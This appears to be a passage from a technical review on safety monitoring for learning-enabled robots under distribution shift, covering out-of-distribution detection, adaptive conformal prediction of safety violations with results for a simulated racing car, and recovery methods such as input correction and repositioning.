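Sinha and colleagues argued in 2022 that engineers should ask whether an unfamiliar input will make the whole robot fail. Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, go further, objecting to systems that abstain whenever they detect a shift, because many shifts do no harm and abstaining leaves the robot inactive. They point to medical monitors, where excessive alarms lead staff to respond less reliably, which endangers patients.

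Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, illustrate the first objection with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass after training. The controller coped well on average with different masses but did worse as gravity increased. They also scored how closely the cart's movements resembled those in training. This score dropped sharply in many settings where the pole stayed up.

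The argument is strongest when the fallback is to do nothing. If the default is nearly as good as the learned behaviour, a needless fallback loses little performance, so unfamiliarity can be a reasonable trigger even though it is often a false alarm.

#### Predicting a safety violation

Lin and colleagues propose predicting the harm itself. Their monitor for a small simulated racing car uses the car's last five states to predict the next five. It then subtracts the required 0.3 m from the smallest predicted distance to a wall to get a safety margin. A negative margin means the car is predicted to come too close.

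The prediction may be wrong, so the monitor also keeps a record of how much earlier predictions overestimated the margin. It raises an alarm if

predicted margin < C,

where C is chosen so that a share 1 − δ_t of the recorded errors are no larger. Suppose the predicted margin is 0.5 m. If 90% of past errors were at most 0.3 m, there is no alarm. If the car's sensors deteriorate and that figure rises to 0.6 m, the same prediction triggers one.

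Ordinary conformal prediction would keep this share fixed. *Adaptive conformal prediction* adjusts it after each outcome:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t).

Here δ is the target error rate, γ controls the speed of adjustment, and e_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded C and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Each miss therefore lowers δ_t by 0.0045, which makes the monitor more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.0005. One miss balances nine successes, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% under any shift.

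That guarantee allows a miss rate of up to 20.5% over 200 steps, about the length of a run with the small car, and about 11% over 2,000 steps. It also limits only the average miss rate, so the misses could all happen at sharp corners, where they matter most. The monitor can't detect an error until the true margin is known, which may be after a collision.

To reduce false alarms, the system also stores badly predicted stretches of driving and uses them to train additional predictors. The table gives recall (the share of violations that the monitor predicted) and then precision (the share of alarms that were correct). The first two shifts affect the small car, and the last is from a race-track simulation in which the car trained with only one other vehicle.

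| Method | 5 of 21 laser rays missing | Strong laser noise | Up to 5 other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| Ordinary conformal | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Adaptive conformal | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
| Adaptive, with retraining | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

The full method predicted nearly all violations, but between a fifth and two-fifths of its alarms were false. Its alarms came on average 4.8 to 4.9 steps before a violation, close to the maximum of five. Whether that is early enough depends on the length of a step. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, five steps would cover only the reaction delay in the stopping example. Lin and colleagues did not connect the monitor to a fallback, so the experiments do not show how many collisions the two together would have prevented.

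#### The predictor can fail too

In the missing-rays test, adaptive conformal prediction alone caught only 56% of violations, no more than ordinary conformal prediction. Retraining the monitor on data from the car with the missing rays raised this to 94%. The main difficulty is that a robot on its first visit to a landing would have no such data from the new condition.

Lin and Lee accept that a safety monitor must keep working under distribution shift. Lin and colleagues' monitor also assumes error-free knowledge of the car's state, its surroundings and every obstacle. On the landing, it would measure the distance to the walls and people's legs, detect plenty of room ahead, and let the robot continue towards the stairs. A detector that picked up the unusual number of small objects would at least raise an alarm.

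Treating every unfamiliar state as dangerous can make a system fall back on its default behaviour too often. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compared safety filters for a robot arm whose learned world model became inaccurate during use. UNISafe, a filter that avoids unfamiliar states, had the lowest failure rate, but it triggered the safety policy so often that the arm stalled and frequently did not finish its task. The paper's own method uses recent observations to estimate how wrong the model is, which allowed the arm to move away from a vase and then resume its work.

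FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), combines two signals, several unfamiliar observations in a row and high uncertainty about what to do next. This should reduce false alarms from harmless changes. But if the alarm requires both signals, it will miss a robot that is confident but wrong in an unfamiliar place.

### Recovering without abstaining

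Lin and Lee also propose bringing the input closer to the training data so that the learned behaviour can continue. Their example is SuperStAR, from *DC4L* (2023), which corrects images before they reach a classifier. It measures how far a set of new images is from a set of familiar ones, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning then selects a sequence of corrections, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast. A separate check tests whether the images are suitable for correction, to reduce the risk of making them worse.

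SuperStAR significantly improved the accuracy of several classifiers on ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs, without changing the classifiers. Its policy also worked on combinations of corruptions and on another data set without being retrained. Lin and Lee describe the recovery as partial.

Correcting the input suits a dirty lens or bad weather, where the input is harder to read but the right answer has not changed. It does not suit a new kind of place, because the correction could make a scan of a landing look like a scan of a corridor. If the hospital robot used a filter that removed small isolated objects as noise, the filter would delete the legs, which are the only sign in the scan that the place is unfamiliar. The corrected scan would be closer to the training data, making a missed fallback more likely.

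A robot can also change its position instead of its input. *InFeR* (2025) describes a navigation system that turns away if the unfamiliar part of the image is on one side, and otherwise reverses its recent movements. It stops and asks a person for help only after a set number of failed attempts. The hospital robot could back up over floor it has just crossed safely, but it would have to check that nobody had followed it onto the landing.
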